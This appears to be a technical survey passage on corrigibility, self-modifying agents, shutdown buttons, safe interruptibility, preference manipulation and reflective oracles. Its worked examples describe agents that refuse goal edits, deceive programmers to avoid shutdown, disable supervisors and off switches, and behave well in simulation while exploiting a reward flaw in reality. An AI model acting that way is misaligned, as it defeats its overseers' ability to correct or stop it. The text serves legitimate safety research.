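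Suppose continuing as before is worth 0.6 under the present goal. An edit would make the agent idle, which is worth 0.1 under the present goal and 1 under the edited goal.

| Value function | Estimate without the edit | Estimate with the edit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Refuses |

The realistic agent would also give up anything less than 0.5 to stop the edit from happening.

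Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to adopt a goal that scores everything 1, because this gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface and submits a command that makes its utility function return 1. It then has no reason to win at chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep collecting its score. An ignorant agent estimates the same value whether or not it edits itself, so it may wreck its own circuits by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts by editing itself will also act optimally by the original goal. It can still make harmless edits, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

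The theorem about realistic agents holds for every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, whereas an earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do, and that edits affect observations and scores only through the agent's behaviour. It covers only the situations the agent encounters, so an edited policy might act badly in others. It also does not rule out the agent tampering with what it observes, for instance by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

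The model also leaves out edits by other people, who may look at the estimate before deciding. Suppose that high estimates make the developers suspicious, and that they carry out the idling edit with probability v when the agent reports v. The expected target by the present goal is

g(v) = 0.6(1 − v) + 0.1v = 0.6 − 0.5v,

which has its fixed point at v = 0.4. If the edited goal scores the outcome whenever there is an edit, the target is 0.6(1 − v) + v instead, and the fixed point is 1. A report of 1 makes the edit certain, and the edited goal then gives idleness full marks. An ignorant estimator reports 0.6, which is consistent with its own assumption that nothing will change. In fact the developers then make the edit 60 per cent of the time, and the average outcome by the present goal is 0.3. Requiring the estimate to be self-consistent therefore doesn't settle which goal it should refer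 to. The designer has to decide that separately.

### The cost of the realistic answer

The realistic function gives the best forecast by the present goal, but the present goal may be a mistake. If the agent's projects turn out to be harmful and the developers are making it idle for that reason, the numbers are the same as before, so the agent still refuses the change. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and two related ones. If an agent's goal is supposed to change as it learns what people want, a realistic agent will prefer to stop learning, because its later versions would pursue something else. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually reduces value by its present estimates.

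In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. It must tolerate being altered or switched off, avoid manipulating its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and make sure any agents it builds are corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues argue that two obvious remedies fail. One is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. If its goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whatever that turns out to involve, it will want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. The other is to penalise deception, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The agent then has a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of deception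 doesn't cover.

They therefore study a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, without trying to prevent or cause a press. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal. Suppose the designers score the outcome by the normal goal if nobody presses the button, and give a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. If normal operation is worth 0.6, what should c be?

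Suppose an agent expects a value of 0.6 from normal operation and receives a reward of c if its programmers press the shutdown button. They will press it with probability 0.5, but the agent can lower this to 0.1 by a deception that reduces its normal value by 0.01. Its expected score is 0.3 + 0.5c if it is honest and 0.531 + 0.1c if it deceives them, so it does better by deceiving them whenever c is below about 0.58. If a trick with the same loss of normal value would raise the probability to 0.9, the agent does better by using it whenever c is above about 0.60. An agent that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose to get someone to press it. Only rewards between about 0.58 and 0.60 avoid both incentives, and the smaller the loss from manipulation, the narrower this range. The range also moves whenever the agent's prospects change, for example when it wins the lottery and has more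 to lose from shutdown.

### Making the agent indifferent

A correction that changes with the agent's prospects can keep the two cases equal in value. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of an AI that people could blow up if it turned against them. The AI would normally try to take control of the explosives or of the person holding the detonator. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to do so.

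Soares and colleagues adapt this to the shutdown button. Let U_N be the normal goal and U_S a goal that rewards safe shutdown. After a press the agent's score is U_S plus the correction

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

where a is the action the agent took before finding out about the button. If normal operation is worth 0.6 and shutting down is worth 1, the correction is −0.4, so shutdown also counts as 0.6. If the agent's prospects improve to 0.8, the correction becomes −0.2.

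Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will pursue U_S after a press, and that it won't sacrifice anything merely to change the probability of a press. Its estimate no longer depends on that probability. In the example with suspicious developers, g(v) would be 0.6 for every v, so the developers could act on the estimate without making it inconsistent. But the estimate then measures how well things would go by the normal goal, given that nobody presses the button, rather than forecasting what will happen.

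This gives the agent a reason to manipulate the button. Suppose it will score 10 by its normal goal if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its estimate is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The average score given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm, even though the coin is still fair. An agent like this may take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If it can't reach the button, it may commit itself to doing damage after bad luck so that the programmers will press it. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help. If the agent estimated what it would have scored had nobody pressed the button, with the coin's result unchanged, building the arm would not raise its estimate.

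A failure that is harder to fix concerns the agents and machines that the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines respond to the shutdown button would slightly reduce normal value. It won't accept that reduction, even if machines that keep running after a press would be disastrous by U_S, because the correction rises by as much as the disaster lowers the expected value of U_S. This follows directly from making the agent behave like a pure maximiser of its normal goal until the press, since such a maximiser has no use for a working shutdown system. Yet Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires that an AI able to modify itself should want to preserve the switch, and should not want to prevent or cause a press.

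Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's original version avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs. If the AI becomes certain that the event that triggers the correction will happen, computing the correction also means dividing zero by zero, so Armstrong recommends using something like a quantum measurement, whose outcome nobody can foresee. He also warns that a self-improving AI might keep the correction but change its goal elsewhere in a way that defeats the correction's purpose.

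Soares and colleagues could not find a way to combine the two goals that met all their requirements. Defining a safe shutdown is also hard. An agent constructing a building could endanger people by stopping every machine at once, but dismantling its work might take days. Four years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed corrigibility as an open problem.

### What learning algorithms do when someone interrupts them

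The agents above calculate what an edit would do. Many real agents instead learn from experience, including the experience of being stopped. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this case. An agent that loses reward when interrupted can learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the red button, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016). Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't affect the policy it eventually learns. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already has this property and that a simple change gives it to SARSA.

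Q-learning and SARSA behave differently here because they use different update targets. For example, suppose a robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.8, or go outdoors, where it gets 1 for carrying boxes and 0 for stopping. A supervisor makes it stop on half its trips outdoors. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, so it values going outdoors at 1, while SARSA uses the value of the action the robot actually takes, so it values going outdoors at 0.5 on average. If the robot can also disable the supervisor before going outdoors, for a penalty of 0.1, both algorithms value that option at 0.9. The SARSA robot disables the supervisor, because 0.9 is more than it expects from either alternative. The Q-learning robot goes straight outdoors, which it values at 1, and the supervisor still stops it on half its trips.

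SARSA's estimate is accurate here, while Q-learning's is twice the reward that the robot gets outdoors. Q-learning doesn't lead the robot to avoid being interrupted, but only because its estimates never account for interruption.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to anything that comes between an agent's policy and its actions, such as a supervisor, a faulty motor or damage the agent has done to itself. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds to the usual model of an environment a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when its policy is π. This probability may depend on the whole policy.

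"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" proves that Q-learning still converges to the optimal values for the environment without action modifications. SARSA has two versions in this setting. "Virtual" SARSA draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy and converges to the same values as Q-learning. "Empirical" SARSA uses the action the agent actually took. It converges to values that account for later modifications if some policy is a best response to the values it produces, but such a policy does not always exist. All these results require the conditions given in the previous section for ordinary Q-learning and SARSA, including that the agent keeps trying every action, a condition that fails if a supervisor always blocks one.

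In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and got the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. In the simulation, completing the task honestly earned 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1. In reality, the rewards were 2 and 3. But whenever the agent entered reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation, and aborted the task for a reward of −3 if the policy would exploit the flaw there. Langlois and Everitt also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

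| Algorithm | Choice | Action in the simulation | Attempted action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Without discounting, Q-learning's estimate for choosing reality would be 2.8, so the estimate is wrong by more than 5. The evolution strategy finds the most rewarding policy, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt therefore consider Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

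The same disregard for modifications can be harmful. In another pair of tests, agents could disable an off switch in one and, in the other, drink whisky that gave a small reward but made most of their later actions random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. These results match the main risks that Everitt and colleagues identify, which are self-damage for ignorant agents and resistance to modification for realistic ones. In simple cases, designers can choose which modifications Q-learning takes into account. If they record the action the agent intended before the whisky interfered, the resulting randomness counts as part of the environment, and the agent learns to avoid the whisky.

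### Edits that improve the estimator

Developers also edit estimators to make them more accurate, without touching the goal. What should an agent forecast today if it knows that a better estimate is coming? In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed an answer for degrees of belief, called the reflection principle:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

If you learn that you will later give A a probability of r, you should give it that probability now. It follows that today's probability must equal the expected value of the later one.

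Suppose a project has a 0.5 chance of success, and a trial in June is equally likely to go well or badly. The estimate will then be 0.7 or 0.3, which average 0.5. If the agent expected an average of 0.6, it would already have a reason to raise today's estimate. If an upgrade will instead let the estimator predict with certainty whether the project will succeed, its output will be 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the expected output is still 0.5. The upgrade may well be worth having, because the agent could drop hopeless projects sooner. Today's estimate of overall value should already include that benefit.

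An estimator can also improve by computing for longer. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily. They design it so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount. They prove that in the long run its probability for a statement matches its current expectation of its own later probability. They also prove a form of self-trust: if the program supposes that its later probability for a statement will exceed p, it now gives that statement a probability of at least about p. This is encouraging because, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, a theorem of mathematical logic prevents reasoners that rely on proof from consistently trusting more powerful ones. But the results hold only in the limit and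 provide little information about any particular day. They also assume that the later probabilities come from the same program, running as designed.

Now suppose that the June edit adds 0.2 to every output, whatever the evidence. After the trial the estimator will output 0.9 or 0.5, for an average of 0.7. The project still has a 0.5 chance of success, so an agent that raised today's estimate to 0.7 would be adopting an error it already knows about. Reflection fails because a later output of 0.9 no longer means a 90 per cent chance. The right response is to subtract the 0.2:

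P_now(success | later output = 0.9) = 0.7.

In this case the agent can still learn from the edited estimator, though it would have nothing left to learn if the edit made the estimator output 0.8 for everything.

According to van Fraassen (1995), the critics' counterexamples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Ulysses expected to want to steer towards the rocks, and he rightly didn't treat this as a reason to want to do so beforehand.

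The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is an improvement. If the estimator has always been 0.2 too low in past records, adding 0.2 is a correction based on evidence, and the agent should make it straight away.

Forecasting is harder still when the estimate affects the outcome. The project team from the first section succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6v when it reads an estimate of v, so the self-consistent estimate is 0.5. If an arbitrary edit makes the team read 0.7 instead, it will work harder and succeed with probability 0.62. An agent that foresees the edit should therefore forecast 0.62, provided the team won't see that forecast. This is higher than the unedited estimate because the edit changes what the team does, but the edited estimate is still 0.08 too high.

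### When people's preferences change

An AI whose goal is set by what a person wants can change that goal by influencing the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The person's state of mind θ determines a reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change both θ and the rest of the world.

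In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates further exposure +100. An AI that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for preferences that can change only once. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

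They compare eight answers to the question of whose ratings should count.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in those preferences |
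| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, but the AI must not alter how they develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no planning ahead | Still favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
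| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

Real-time reward resembles the hedonistic value function, since it scores each step by the preferences held at that step. Initial reward resembles the realistic value function. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him believing in them and pull him back if he starts to doubt them. Retraining on his current preferences may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

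An AI that optimizes initial reward can also drive people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, while he rates every step −10.

ParetoUD is their own proposal. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have, and no other qualifying policy scores higher under one of these functions without scoring lower under another. This permits influence that all the person's possible selves would welcome, but one dissenting self is enough to rule a policy out. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. If we applied this test to the idling edit, with carrying on as the inactive option, the edit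 would fail even if it were a necessary correction, because it scores 0.1 under the present goal, while carrying on scores 0.6.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can determine which influence is legitimate. They point out that the same numbers also fit a different story about Bob, in which the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone can't distinguish the two cases. Similarly, the figures for the idling edit are the same whether the edit is sabotage or a correction.

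Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD is too conservative, because people's preferences always develop through interaction and an AI can't avoid affecting them. They would let the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change the person. For example, it must not create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values. People should also endorse what happened when they look back on it with their final preferences. On its own, this last condition has the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Kanwal and Tran's further limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs would have to exclude such cases. Their framework is a sketch, and someone still has to decide how to measure each kind of change and how much to allow.

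*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to whole societies, whose values drift between generations or shift abruptly. A personalised assistant that targets a user's current preferences doesn't account for these changes. Recommendations can also contaminate later training data, which makes users more alike and serves them less well.

Even without an AI's influence, it can be hard to tell which changes an estimator should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgements changed over several sessions. In two groups, the later judgements drew on fewer of the features in each scenario. A record of their choices alone wouldn't show why. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should learn from their later answers, or they may have stopped considering all the information, in which case the earlier answers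 are the better guide.

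## Reflective oracles and agents that reason about themselves

The realistic value function relies on a prediction of what the edited agent will do. That agent may also be predicting its own later versions or other agents that are predicting it. Everitt and colleagues assume such predictions are available, but no program can make them in every case.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a program P always halts and correctly predicts the output of every program that halts with output 0 or 1. We can then write a program M that runs P on M's own source code and returns the opposite of P's prediction. (Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a program can always obtain its own source code.) P's prediction for M is therefore wrong, so P cannot exist. A program that predicts by simulation fails differently. It never halts on M, because it simulates M, which runs the predictor, which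 simulates M again, and so on.

Extra computing power doesn't help. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. A program with a halting oracle could predict all ordinary programs, but not all programs that use the same oracle, since one of those could again do the opposite of what was predicted. A program with a stronger oracle could predict those, but not all programs that use the stronger oracle. Under this scheme an agent can fully model only agents weaker than itself, so two equally powerful agents cannot fully model each other.

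The contradiction resembles that of Holmes and Moriarty, and Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, resolve it in the same way, by allowing random answers. Their machines are programs that can toss coins and query an oracle O. A query (M, p) asks whether machine M returns 1 with probability greater than p, where p is a rational number and M may itself query O. The oracle is reflective if, for every M that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1,

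P(M returns 1) > p implies that O answers 1 for certain, and

P(M returns 1) < p implies that O answers 0 for certain.

If the two numbers are equal, O may answer at random, with any probability. Every call uses fresh randomness.

Now suppose M queries O about itself at p = 0.5 and returns the opposite of the answer. If O answers 1 with probability q, M returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.5, O would have to answer 1 with certainty, but then M would never return 1, a contradiction. If 1 − q were below 0.5, O would have to answer 0 with certainty, but then M would always return 1, also a contradiction. The only consistent value is q = 0.5, because M then returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, where O may randomise.

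### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle can easily answer consistently about a single liar, a machine that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, but a reflective oracle has to answer consistently about every machine at once, including machines that query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

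A candidate fixed point is a pair of infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The first list contains, for every machine M and threshold p, the probability query(M, p) that the oracle answers 1. The second contains eval(M) for every machine, which is meant to be the probability that M returns 1. In an arbitrary candidate, the lists may be inconsistent with each other or with what the machines do.

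The set-valued map assigns to each candidate the set of its possible corrections. In a correction, the new query(M, p) is 1 if the old eval(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if it equals p. The new eval(M) depends on the first operation that M performs, if we treat the state of M after that operation as a new machine:

- If M halts, the new eval(M) is its output. (An output other than 0 or 1 allows any value.)
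- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, it is the old eval(N).
- If M tosses a coin and becomes N or N′, it is the average of eval(N) and eval(N′), weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If M calls the oracle and becomes N′ on the answer 1 and N on the answer 0, it is q·eval(N′) + (1 − q)·eval(N), where q is the old query probability for that call.

The conditions of the theorem hold. The space of candidates is a product of closed intervals, so it is non-empty and convex, and it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem even though it has infinitely many coordinates. The map restricts each entry of a correction separately, either to a single number or to the whole interval, so every set of corrections is non-empty, closed and convex.

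To show that the graph is closed, we take a sequence of candidates that converges entry by entry, with corrections that also converge. The equations for eval involve only sums and products, so they also hold in the limit. If eval(M) is above p in the limit, it is above p from some point in the sequence onwards. The corrected query(M, p) is therefore 1 from that point on, and so is its limit. The same argument gives 0 when eval(M) is below p in the limit. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, any value of query(M, p) is allowed.

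Some candidate therefore belongs to its own set of corrections. Its second list has to agree with the machines' behaviour. By induction on the number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M returns 0 within T steps. If M is certain to halt, these bounds converge as T grows, so eval(M) equals the probability that M returns 1, and the first list describes a reflective oracle. If M may run forever, a gap remains between the bounds, and eval(M) can lie anywhere in it. In effect, the oracle assigns the probability that M never halts to one output or the other.

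The oracle randomises at the jump, so the filled-in values describe its actual behaviour, unlike in the example of the team that works hard only below a threshold.

### Three machines that consult the oracle about themselves

A machine can use the oracle to sample its own output without running itself. It tosses k coins to pick one of the thresholds 0, 1/2ᵏ, 2/2ᵏ, …, (2ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ at random, then queries the oracle about itself at that threshold. If the machine returns 1 with probability x, the oracle answers 1 at every threshold below x and 0 at every threshold above it. The probability that the machine gets the answer 1 is therefore between x and x + 1/2ᵏ. With ten coins, this probability differs from x by at most 0.001.

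What the machine does with the answer determines x:

| What the machine returns | Equation | Consistent values of x, with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 0.2, 0 with probability 0.2, otherwise the answer | x = 0.2 + 0.6a | 0.5, to within 0.0015 |
| The opposite of the answer | x = 1 − a | 0.5, to within 0.0005 |
| The answer | x = a | 0, 1/1,024, 2/1,024, …, 1 |

The first machine corresponds to the project team example at the start, with the reaction function 0.2 + 0.6v and the same fixed point. The second corresponds to the liar example, with the reaction function 1 − v. Retraining oscillates for that function, but every reflective oracle already gives consistent answers. The third machine corresponds to an estimator that copies a forecast of its own output. With the same source code, it can return 1 with any of 1,025 consistent probabilities, depending on the reflective oracle.

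*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) describes a search that removes the rounding. The machine starts with the interval from 0 to 1, queries the oracle at the midpoint and tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer and stops. On tails, it moves to the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1, or to the lower half if it was 0, and repeats. This takes two queries on average, and the output is 1 with probability exactly x.

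The same work uses this search to build a universal oracle machine f(n, m). For every oracle machine that turns an input m into a probability, there is some n for which f(n, m) gives the same probability on every input. Ordinary programs that always halt have no such universal program, because the function 1 − f(n, n) would differ from every function f covers. With a reflective oracle, f covers that function too, at some index e, and the only consequence is that f(e, e) = 1 − f(e, e) = 1/2.

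### Agents whose only decision is a query

Fallenstein and colleagues build an agent out of one such query. Let W(a) be a program that simulates the world if the agent takes action a, where a is 0 or 1, and let u be a utility between 0 and 1. Define a machine E that returns 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2.

The probability that E returns 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent queries the oracle about E at threshold 0.5 and takes the action that matches the answer. If action 0 earns $20 with utility 1, and action 1 earns $15 with utility 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets $20. When the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise its answer, which makes the agent's action random too.

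The world program can contain other agents of the same kind. Each makes a single oracle query and stops, so simulating them causes no infinite regress. Opponents are part of the environment, so this set-up doesn't need the separate list of players used in classical game theory. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone, if and only if the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, both agents must play heads half the time.

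The theorem works in both directions, so every equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. Suppose two agents each choose between projects X and Y. Each gets 1 if both choose X, 0.5 if both choose Y, and 0 otherwise. This game has three equilibria: both choose X, both choose Y, or each chooses X with probability 1/3 and gets 1/3 on average. Under an oracle that produces the second equilibrium, both agents correctly estimate that X is worth 0 and Y is worth 0.5, so they choose Y and get half of what they would get if both chose X.

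Neither agent's program contains a rule for choosing among equilibria. The choice is already built into the oracle, and the existence proof gives no reason to expect a good one. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. Modeling self-referring estimates this way therefore assumes that one self-consistent estimate has been chosen, without explaining which one the agent reaches.

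### An agent that belongs to its own hypotheses

The agents described so far know the world program. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has to learn it. Its hypotheses are all the environments that programs can generate. Each has a prior weight of about 2 to the power of minus the length of its shortest description, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI updates the weights as it observes and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the resulting mixture. But AIXI itself is not computable in the sense that its hypotheses must be, so they don't include an environment containing a second AIXI. In such an environment, AIXI's forecasts may never converge to the truth.

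Game theorists had already met this difficulty. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally on its beliefs and gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. The hard part is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The example starts with the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief about these strategies is also in the class. If tit for tat, which copies the opponent's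 last move, is added, the best responses fall outside the class. Enlarging the class to include them changes the beliefs and therefore the best responses, which may again fall outside it.

Leike and colleagues take as hypotheses all environments that machines with access to a fixed reflective oracle can generate. Some of these machines never produce an output, but the oracle assigns the missing probability, so every machine's forecast has probabilities that sum to one. A machine with the oracle can compute the mixture of all the hypotheses, so the mixture is itself a hypothesis in the class. Such a machine can also estimate the value of each action under the mixture and break exact ties with a query like the one above. The optimal agent is therefore an oracle machine too, and an environment that contains several such agents is one of each agent's hypotheses.

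Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows an advantage of including a pure predictor in its own hypothesis class. If every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it and the odd bits follow no computable pattern, Solomonoff's original predictor, which AIXI uses, can fail to learn the repetition. The reflective predictor always learns it. To prove this, Kusum constructs a hypothesis that predicts a repeat at even positions and uses the predictor's own forecasts at odd ones. The class contains this hypothesis because it contains the predictor. The predictor's total logarithmic loss can therefore exceed that of the hypothesis by at most L ln 2, where L is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis. The two make identical forecasts at odd positions, so the whole excess comes from the even ones. If L is 100, the predictor can give a repeat less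 than 90 per cent probability at no more than 657 even positions in the infinite sequence.

### How far a computer can approximate the oracle

The existence proof doesn't construct an oracle, but a second proof by Leike and colleagues does. It shows that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which means a program can print a sequence of approximations that converges to the right answer, though nobody can tell how close the current approximation is.

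The program lists all queries and works with partial oracles. A partial oracle of level k covers the first k queries, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. The program runs each machine in those queries for k steps to check whether the partial oracle already contradicts itself. It extends a consistent partial oracle one level at a time and backtracks when every extension fails. Because a reflective oracle exists, some path continues forever, and each level has only finitely many options, so the program revises any given answer only finitely often.

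A reflective oracle therefore cannot decide which programs halt. If it could, a machine could use this ability to compute the limit of these approximations to within 1/3, look up the oracle's answer about itself, and do the opposite. The random answers at the threshold remove just enough information to prevent this.

Limit computability is a much weaker guarantee than the convergence rates for retraining, but it does show that a computer can approach the objects these results describe. The guarantee is stronger for a finite set of queries. Fallenstein and colleagues turn any such set into a game, provided that the machines query only members of the set, a bounded number of times. An equilibrium of the game gives the oracle's answers, though finding one is hard in general.

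### What the grain of truth does and does not secure

When the agents don't know the game, a grain of truth does not guarantee that they converge to equilibrium. Leike and colleagues construct two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies forever without approaching equilibrium. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two rounds in three. The other always plays heads and wins one in three, although it could win every round by playing the opposite of its opponent's pattern. Each holds a prior under which any departure from its routine almost certainly leads to zero reward from then on, so neither ever departs or discovers that this belief is false.

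Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling. The agent periodically draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true until the next draw, which makes the agent explore. If all agents do this, then in any computable game and for every ε > 0, the probability that a given agent is playing within ε of its best response tends to 1. The agents still don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise.

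Players who know the game they are playing don't need to explore. The 2016 work implied this by appeal to Kalai and Lehrer, but Wyeth and colleagues found that it had neither stated nor proved the result correctly, and they supply a proof. They construct a single mixed strategy that gives some weight to every strategy in the class and that a player can use as its belief about any opponent. If all players in a repeated game hold such beliefs and respond optimally, their play eventually resembles that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. This holds even for matching pennies, whose only equilibrium is random. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic optimal strategy, but these players randomise because they let the oracle break exact ties.

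All the players must use the same oracle, which coordinates them before they have observed anything. Wyeth and colleagues concede that equilibria arise naturally here only to the extent that it is natural to give the players a common oracle. If the two agents in the project example consulted different oracles, one could choose X and the other Y, each expecting the other to make the same choice.

### Self-AIXI, which learns what it will do

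AIXI values an action on the assumption that it will act optimally ever after, and has to plan its whole future to find out what that means. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that replaces most of this planning with a prediction of itself. Self-AIXI keeps two mixtures. One, ξ, covers possible environments, and the agent updates it on what it observes. The other, ζ, covers policies the agent might be running, and the agent updates it on its own past actions. The value of an action a after a history h is then

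Q(h, a) = the expected return if the agent takes a now and ζ chooses every later action, in an environment drawn from ξ.

The agent takes the action with the highest Q. The value estimator Q relies explicitly on ζ, a model of the agent's own behaviour, which creates a feedback loop. The chosen action is a small improvement on the behaviour ζ predicted. Once the action enters the history, ζ learns to predict such improvements, and the Q values rise. MuZero similarly trains its policy to predict the results of its own search.

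Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and the optimal value under ξ goes to zero. The core of their proof is that the agent's total shortfall is less than β/(1 − γ(1 + α)) if a single change of action can never gain more than β on average. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the bound is about 0.018. As ζ learns to predict the agent, β shrinks to zero.

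The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the agent's actual policy must be among those ζ considers. Catt and colleagues left open which large class of policies would satisfy this, and Wyeth and colleagues later showed that the policies computable with a reflective oracle do. Second, the expected shortfall after the worst available action must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent takes. Catt and colleagues call such an agent "sensible off-policy" and conjecture that Self-AIXI qualifies except in exotic cases.

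A small example shows why some such condition is necessary. Each day an agent can go left for a reward of 0.5, or go right and then choose between rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose all the policies in ζ go left, but 90 per cent of the weight is on policies that would take the 0 after going right and 10 per cent is on policies that would take the 1. The agent expects only 0.1 from going right, so it goes left. This is consistent with every policy in the mixture, so the weights never change. If the agent ever went right, it would take the 1. It predicts its actual behaviour correctly every day, but keeps going left because it is wrong about what it would do after going right.

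In experiments with simplified versions of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

### An agent inside the universe it predicts

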